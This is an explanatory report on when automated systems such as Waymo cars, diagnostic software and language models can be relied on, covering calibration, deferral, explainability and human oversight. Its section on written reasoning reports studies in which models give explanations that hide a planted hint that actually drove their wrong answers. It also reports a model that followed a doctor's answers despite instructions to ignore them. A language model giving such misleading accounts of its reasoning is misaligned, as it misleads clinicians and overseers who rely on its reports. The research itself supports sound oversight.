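The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the ban alongside the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Both can be true because the closed-lane incidents are rare. Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it covered roughly 22 million miles between 1 October and 9 November and had 11 of these incidents, about one for every two million miles. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, they would add one injury crash per 200 million miles, a distance over which Waymo's cars usually have about 134. The average would hardly change, but a worker would face a serious risk every time a car drove into the closed lane.

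Potter notes that in earlier disputes Waymo has pointed to its large reductions in injuries and serious crashes. These reductions are good evidence about safety on surface streets, but they don't answer the DMV's concern because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

The failed repairs raise a further doubt about how well Waymo understands its own system. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a company has found the cause of a fault. A repair aimed at the right cause works 95% of the time, and one aimed at the wrong cause works 20% of the time. If the fault comes back, the chance that the company had found the cause is

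(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%.

The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would lower the regulator's confidence. The regulator should also be less willing to trust the company's claim that the next repair will work.

A fault can recur even after a useful repair, either because it has a new cause, as in the January incident in Austin, or because the repair made it rarer without removing it. Waymo listed 13 cars entering construction zones over about five weeks in April and May, and 11 over about six weeks in the autumn, when its fleet was larger. The rate may therefore have improved, but by much less than one would expect if the repair had dealt with the cause.

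Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. More miles on open freeways would do little to restore confidence, because the useful evidence would be how the cars handle closed lanes. To show a failure rate below 1%, Waymo would again need about 300 successes in a row at different closures. The layouts of cones, signs and police cars would have to vary, because sending 300 cars past the same roadworks would mostly test the same decision.

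## Can a system show when it should not be relied on?

A system that fails mostly on certain kinds of cases can still be safe to use if people can identify those cases in time. The system's output may help them do this if it includes a confidence level for each answer or reasons that a person can check.

### Confidence and calibration

A system's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, nine in ten of the answers given at 90% confidence are right, as are seven in ten of those given at 70%. The table shows two invented systems that answer the same 1,000 cases.

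| Stated confidence | Cases | Right answers, system A | Right answers, system B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 455 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 180 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 905 | 905 |

Systems A and B are equally accurate overall, but A is perfectly calibrated, while B is right about 90% of the time whatever confidence it states. Researchers often summarise such a mismatch as the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. System B's gap is 8 points on 500 cases, zero on 300 and 20 points on 200, so its expected calibration error is 8 points, or 0.08.

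A low calibration error is not enough by itself. A system that stated 90.5% confidence in every answer would have an error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers check for this by letting a system keep only its most confident cases and plotting the error rate on those cases against the share it keeps. These are three points on each system's curve:

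| Share of cases kept | Error rate, system A | Error rate, system B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

System A becomes much safer if it hands its less confident cases to a person. System B's curve is almost flat, so handing over cases barely improves its performance on the ones it keeps.

### When to hand a case to a person

Deferral means that a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The standard rule for when to do so comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, C_E the cost of an error and C_P the cost of asking a person. Keeping the case has an expected cost of p × C_E, so the system should defer when

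p × C_E > C_P, or p > C_P / C_E.

If an error is as bad as 50 reviews by a doctor, the system should defer whenever its chance of error is above 2%. System A would then keep the 500 cases at 99% confidence and defer the rest. Counting each error as 50 reviews, the total is 5 × 50 + 500 = 750, compared with 4,750 if it kept every case and 1,000 if it deferred every case. System B would also keep 500 cases but get 45 of them wrong, for a total of 2,750. Because its confidence is wrong, following the rule is worse than having a doctor review every case.

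This calculation assumes that the doctor never makes mistakes. If the doctor's chance of error on the case is h, the system should defer when (p − h) × C_E > C_P. So even a very uncertain system should keep a case if the doctor is at least as likely to be wrong.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that makes this comparison. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic program without changing it. It uses past cases, each with the program's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, to learn at which scores the clinicians are more likely to be right than the program. It then defers new cases with those scores to clinicians.

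Researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. If the usual two readers had taken the cases it deferred, the screening programme would have found as many cancers while recalling 41 women per 1,000 for more tests instead of 48. Readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7. For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial programs that read chest X-rays. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and no deferral rule based on their scores could have helped much, even one that the researchers fitted to the test cases.

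These were simulations that used opinions clinicians had already given. In a clinic, a doctor may know that the program has declined to answer, which can change her decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding doubtful AI predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more conditions when the AI abstained, perhaps because some took an abstention to mean that there was nothing to find. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that they missed more than clinicians working without AI. A deferral message should therefore make clear that the program has not ruled anything out.

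### Lists of possible diagnoses

A system can give a list of diagnoses that probably includes the right one, instead of a single answer with a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) compares this method, called conformal prediction, to a doctor's differential diagnosis. A longer list means more uncertainty, so a clinic could rely on the system's diagnosis when the list has one entry and send the patient to a doctor when it has several.

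To build 95% lists, a developer might take 999 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each patient, she records the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. She ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 950th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 4%. For a new patient with a headache, the model gives 70% to migraine, 20% to tension headache, 5% to bleeding around the brain and less than 4% to each other diagnosis, so the list contains the first three.

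This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the probability the model assigns to her true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. So it has a 95% chance of being in the top 950, which puts the diagnosis on her list.

However, the 95% is an average over patients, so a method can meet it while always failing for some of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a method that is always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for older patients to reach 95% overall. For predictions of a quantity such as blood pressure, no method can guarantee 95% for every individual without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are too wide to be useful.

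A method can limit its failure rate in every large group of patients by meeting a stricter limit overall. If it fails for at most 0.5% of all patients, its failure rate in a group that makes up a tenth of them cannot exceed 5%, even if every failure falls in that group. But a guarantee of 99.5% requires much wider ranges than one of 95%, and Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions, no method that protects every possible group of that size can give much narrower ones.

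*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found the same problem in data from real patients at American hospitals. The standard method met its overall target but fell short for several clinically important groups. Methods designed to protect such groups often produced much longer lists.

The guarantee can also fail badly after a distribution shift. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), kidney disease models meant to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 22% to 25% of the time for a different group of patients. Two of them still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, which suggested certainty even though they were wrong about three quarters of the time. Such a drop clearly shows that a model does not suit its new patients, but a hospital can detect it only if it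 later learns the true diagnoses. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests recalibrating with new cases from each setting, which also requires known diagnoses.

### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis et al., 2026) tested this approach with six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.06, closely followed by GPT-5. GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident.

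The average error across the models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A model with a low overall error can therefore still be confidently wrong often in a particular subject.

Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to patients, even for skin, the best-calibrated subject in those questions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. At the highest confidence rating, five out of five, GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses agreed with dermatologists' only 47% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's agreed 67% of the time. The models were also about as confident on cases the dermatologists found hard as on easy ones. The study advises against using these ratings to decide which patients need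 a doctor.

A model should also become less confident when it lacks something it needs to answer a question. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 exam questions. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, while the small model Mistral-7B was right half the time with an average confidence of 99%. The researchers then removed the correct answer from each question and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%.

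GPT-5 looks worse on this measure, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. If a clinic had sent every answer with confidence of 80% or less to a doctor, it would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's confidence was therefore a better warning than its choice of answer. The test was slightly unfair, because the question was still complete and only the correct option was missing.

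Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions outside medicine. The model gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Nearly all its answers fell in that range, so a deferral rule based on confidence would have had little basis for separating right answers from wrong ones.

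Another approach is to use the probability that the model assigns to its answer as it generates the text. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for every model tested, but only slightly for GPT-4o. Companies do not always make these probabilities available, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

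### Unfamiliar conditions

A program's confidence is least reliable when a case is unlike anything in its training data. A program trained to distinguish ten skin diseases may have to divide its confidence among those ten, even if the photograph shows a carpet. Developers can add a separate check that measures how much an input differs from the training data or tests for a specific problem, as IDx-DR does for poor picture quality. Such checks catch obvious mismatches, but they may miss a disease that was absent from the training data if the picture looks ordinary.

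A driverless car has to recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Some of its limits are easy to check, because a map can mark the streets where it may drive and a forecast can predict snow. The car has to detect others as it drives, such as deep water or a closed lane. It must also respond well to what it detects, which Waymo's car failed to do at the flood in San Antonio.

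A level 4 car must be able to stop without a person taking over. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip should not continue. Despite the name, such a stop can still be dangerous. A car stopped in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, one stopped in a narrow street may block an ambulance, and one stopped in floodwater leaves its passengers in danger.

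A car should compare the risk of stopping with the risk of going on. Suppose driving slowly through unfamiliar roadworks has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious crash, stopping in the freeway lane has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and pulling onto the hard shoulder has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The car should use the shoulder if there is one and otherwise keep driving slowly. These figures are invented, and a real car would have to estimate its own risks in the conditions where its estimates are least reliable. It is safer to avoid the choice, for example by leaving the freeway before a storm arrives.

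Deferral is usually easier in medicine than in driving. If IDx-DR cannot read a patient's retinal images, she can see an eye doctor the next week, and the delay will rarely harm her. But a patient with a sudden severe headache may be in danger while she waits, as a car's passengers may be. A chatbot that declines to assess her headache should tell her to seek emergency care, not just say that it does not know.

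### Must a system be able to explain itself?

Confidence scores don't explain a decision, and many people think a system should not make critical decisions unless someone can understand how it reaches them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use models simple enough to inspect for such decisions. One such model is a score that adds a few points for age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. A doctor can follow the sum and notice if it leaves out something important about her patient.

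Rudin objects to the common alternative of keeping a complex model and adding a second method to explain it. The explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it is accurate for 90% of decisions, a doctor can't tell whether it is accurate for her patient. Rudin also argues that simple models need not be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as laboratory results.

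Her argument is weaker for photographs and free text, where a simple sum of measurements doesn't work. IDx-DR is a partial compromise. It has a separate detector for each sign of damage, and a specialist can look for the same signs in the photograph, but the detectors are still hard to inspect.

The philosopher Alex John London disagrees with the demand for explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. When causes are not fully understood, he argues, careful tests of whether something works are a better guide than a plausible account of why it should.

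A patient would surely prefer an unexplained program that has passed a good trial to a well-explained one that has not, but a trial only shows how accurate a program is on patients like those it enrolled. The model that used chest drains as a clue to a collapsed lung did well on test images from the same collection as its training images. London could rightly reply that someone should have tested it on patients without drains, but someone first had to suspect the problem. An explanation can help a developer find such a shortcut even if it gives doctors little help with individual patients.

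In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations may help developers audit a model, but doubt that they can justify trust in a single decision. Many imaging programs offer a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the result but doesn't show how the program interpreted them. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a lung may assume that the program found the same signs of pneumonia that she would look for, and feel reassured without good reason.

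### What explanations do for clinicians

Explanations seem to add little to accuracy in practice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

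An explanation might still help if it exposed a bad prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), they randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and some of the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

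Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

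The clinicians were reading case descriptions rather than treating patients, and a different kind of explanation might have worked better. But the result is strong evidence that doctors will not necessarily notice a program's mistake just because they can see what influenced its answer.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the real process

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heatmap. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A convincing explanation may be unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) points out that a model can answer a clinical question correctly while citing facts that did not influence its answer.

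*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The researchers asked each model for its reasoning, blanked out one step at a time and ran the question again. Removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. They take this as a sign that the reasoning often did not drive the answer, but the remaining steps may simply have been enough to support it. If three symptoms all point to pneumonia, a doctor who relied on all three would usually reach the same diagnosis without one of them.

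Their other main test is more convincing. They added a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. The hint must have caused most of these errors. Yet ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned it, and Claude's mentioned it in only about half of these cases. A doctor who read the explanations would usually not have learned what had caused the model's error.

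This study was small, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that it covered only multiple-choice questions. Results also vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models trained to reason at length before answering were substantially more faithful than others, though it tested only one kind of hint.

Written reasons can still help a doctor who treats them as claims to check. If a model suggests bleeding around the brain because the headache came on within seconds, she can ask the patient whether it did. The answer is useful whether or not that detail influenced the model. But checking the stated reasons can't show her what the explanation leaves out, such as a misleading hint in the model's input, so she still has to consider what else could explain the headache.

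## Does a human check make the decision safer?

Having a person review an AI system's decisions is a common safeguard against errors. Review prevents some errors but also causes some, because the reviewer can overturn a correct decision.

### When review helps

Suppose a system errs in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share o of its correct answers. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is

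e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o.

The first part is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Review therefore helps only if

c × e > o × (1 − e).

A system that errs in 5% of 1,000 cases makes 50 errors. If a reviewer corrects 40% of them and overturns 3% of the system's correct answers, she removes 20 errors but adds about 28, so the total rises to about 58. The table shows how the same reviewer would affect a worse system and a better one.

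| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |

This reviewer helps only if the system is wrong in more than 7% of cases. To improve on the system with a 1% error rate, she would have to overturn fewer than about four in every 1,000 of its correct answers. A check that helped when a system was new can therefore become harmful as the system improves.

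The formula counts all errors equally. If the 20 errors she removes are missed cancers and the 28 she adds are false alarms, patients are much better off, even though the total rises. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it does not improve accuracy.

### Doctors working with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4, now an old model, improved doctors' diagnoses. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored both the final diagnosis and the reasoning, giving points for plausible diseases, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

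The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained so little from it perhaps because many did not know how to use it. 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month, whereas the researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts. The 92% is a rough figure, based on three runs through six cases, and the marking scheme may favour a model that writes out every point.

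Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases to test whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out any disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis first, and 43 wrote down their own answers before seeing it.

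Doctors who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%. The 43 doctors in the second group had scored 75% on their first answers, which served as the comparison figure for doctors without AI. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from thinking about the case again. The model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the measure, and neither group of doctors beat it.

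Whether doctors saw the model's analysis before or after giving their own made no clear difference to their overall score, though the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, compared with 3% when it had not. It sometimes followed the doctor's answers despite instructions to ignore them. A model's second opinion is therefore less useful than it seems if the model has already read the doctor's.

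In this arrangement, the doctor answers first and the model reviews the answer. After these doctors saw the model's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, which was about one in twelve of all cases.

In a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that can be sold for medical use in the European Union, doctors were faster with the tool but no more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the study, a preprint by Johannes Knitza and colleagues. They randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three difficult published cases with or without the tool. Doctors who used it took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. The first diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with the tool and 35.0% without it.

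Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the doctors who used it did exactly as well as if they had copied its first answer. Knitza and colleagues found signs that many relied on it too much. The doctors' average confidence rose from 39% before they used the tool to 57% afterwards, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. If a hospital bought the tool to save time, some of the time saved would probably come from doctors checking less.

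An earlier trial in the same specialty, which Knitza also worked on, had a better result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. The students with the model took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it. The two trials differed in too many ways to prove that the extra time caused the better result, but they suggest that people add very little to a model's answer unless they take the time to work through it.

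### When people and machines beat both alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, but 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone. Adding a person to a good AI therefore often doesn't improve the results, even though people usually do better with AI than without it.

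The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a single study, two of which went in opposite directions:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
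| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. For example, people who are bad at spotting fake reviews are also bad at recognising the AI's mistakes, so they correct few of them and overturn many right answers.

This is a problem for policies that keep a person in charge as systems improve, because the person adds least when the system is already better than she is. But the average may understate how well people and AI can do together. In over 95% of the human–AI systems tested, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and very few experiments divided the task so that each did the part they were better at. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues,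 2026) points out that the typical experiment also consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. A radiologist who has worked with the same program for two years may know its weaknesses much better than those participants could.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having information that should lead one to reject it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this tendency in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build confidence and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

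*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Following every AI suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have produced 12 errors. With the rates in the table, the formula gives about 15 errors for inexperienced readers checking the suggestions and between 11 and 12 for very experienced readers. Even the very experienced readers would have gained almost nothing, because they rejected nearly as many good suggestions as bad ones. Some of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories and mattered little to the patient.

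A hospital would not tolerate a program that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment cannot show how often radiologists are misled in practice. It does show that having a radiologist check the AI's answer is not enough to stop errors. Experience seems to protect readers more on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the difference between the two groups is large.

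Reviewers also lose attention over time. In experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they began missing more of them. A more reliable system makes this problem worse because its reviewer has fewer errors to find. Someone who checks 100 cases a day will see about one error a day if the system's error rate is 1%, but only about one every 100 working days if the rate is 0.01%. By then she has seen thousands of correct answers in a row and has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

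### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also get worse at catching errors because the machine now does the work that kept her in practice. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how Polish doctors who regularly used such a program performed when it was switched off.

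Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other factors may have affected the result. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload could also have made doctors less thorough, and doctors may have chosen to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas. A different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, called its result a "reassuring signal" that doctors may learn from the software over time.

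A doctor who is there to catch what the AI misses needs the skill that the Polish study suggests she may be losing. The loss would matter less if the AI were always available and the doctor and AI together found more disease. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British service that provides journalists with expert comment, imagined a defender of the technology asking "who cares if more cancer is identified". A clinic can guard against the loss of skill by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking how many adenomas they find.

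### Supervising a car

A doctor who reviews a scan can usually take another minute, but a person supervising a car may have only a second or two. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, even though a human operator was in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

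According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was over 100 metres away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous movements with each switch, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

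The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. But Uber had made the operator's task harder. It had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the footage from the camera that recorded whether operators were watching the road. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied instead on an operator who could get bored. Volvo's later simulations suggested that the emergency braking would have prevented the collision in most variations of the scenario.

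Drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance have the same job as Uber's operator, usually with less training. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a three-year investigation of Autopilot that reviewed hundreds of crashes. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have contributed. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of the drivers in the crashes it analysed braked or steered too late or not at all.

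NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's method of keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what the system allowed them to do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings, but further crashes led the agency to open an inquiry into whether the recall was enough. These crashes show that drivers often fail to step in even when they have time. NHTSA did not compare them with crashes over similar miles driven without Autopilot, so it is unclear from this evidence whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous on average.

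At level 3, the car must warn the driver when she needs to take over. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to do so, but some take much longer. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over at their own pace, with no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. People respond faster when a warning is urgent, but they may have their hands on the wheel before they know where the other cars are.

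Relying on the driver is therefore reasonable in a level 3 car that gives ten seconds' notice, but a car that gives 0.2 seconds' notice has in effect no human check.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's driverless taxis can still get help from remote staff. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* explains that the car's software contacts these workers when it needs information. They do not watch the cars for trouble, which avoids much of the problem of fading attention, because a worker who receives a question knows that something needs a decision. But the staff can help only if the software detects its own uncertainty, and nothing would have prompted Uber's software to ask about Herzberg until it was too late.

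A human check can also fail because the person gives a wrong answer, as happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote agent to say whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The NTSB reports clear weather and daylight, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation.

In Tempe, the human check failed to correct the software's error. In Austin, it overturned a correct decision, since the car had already stopped where the law required it to. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent got it wrong. A person is not a reliable check on a task that people often get wrong themselves. Five other drivers also wrongly passed the bus, three after the Waymo car stopped, a fourth before the agent replied, and a fifth behind the Waymo car. Waymo told CBS News that human drivers in Austin once committed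 more than 10,000 school bus violations a year.

The car could have treated the agent's answer as evidence rather than as an instruction. Suppose its sensors indicate a 90% chance that a bus is loading. Remote staff wrongly answer "No" for 2% of loading buses and rightly answer "No" for 98% of the others. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%.

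These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the car should stay where it is and ask someone else, because driving on could kill a child and waiting delays the trip by a minute.

Waymo says its software can reject advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. All seven companies that Markey wrote to said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but none would disclose how often its cars ask for help. Waymo's crash rate depends on both its software and its remote staff. Without knowing how often the staff step in, outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety depends on them, or how many of the software's right decisions the staff overturn.

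The report also criticises Waymo for basing half of its remote staff overseas, where they need only a local driving licence and their connections have a delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. These are reasonable concerns in general, but they probably don't explain what happened in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, and a delay of 150 milliseconds makes little difference when both vehicles are standing still. A slow connection is much more dangerous at Tesla, where remote staff can also drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph.

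### What a useful check needs

The most basic requirement for a human check is enough time. Uber's operator got a fifth of a second's warning, and a doctor with a long queue of alerts may have little time for each. A hospital that introduces a program to cut staff hours should be cautious about relying on those same staff to catch the program's mistakes.

A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system. A radiologist who forms her own opinion before seeing the program's has something to compare it with. The Swedish breast screening trial partly followed this principle by having radiologists read each image before turning on the program's markings. In Everett and colleagues' study, however, doctors made somewhat better final decisions when they saw the model's analysis first, as one would expect when the model is better than the doctor. An independent first opinion is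 still valuable for catching the model's mistakes, and the model should not be given that opinion before it produces its own.

Human checkers also need the authority to overrule the system, and overruling it should be easier when that is the safer choice. One remote agent could reasonably have the power to keep a car waiting, but sending it past a possible school bus might require two agents. Similarly, any nurse could refer a patient whom a screening program had cleared, but only a specialist could cancel a referral.

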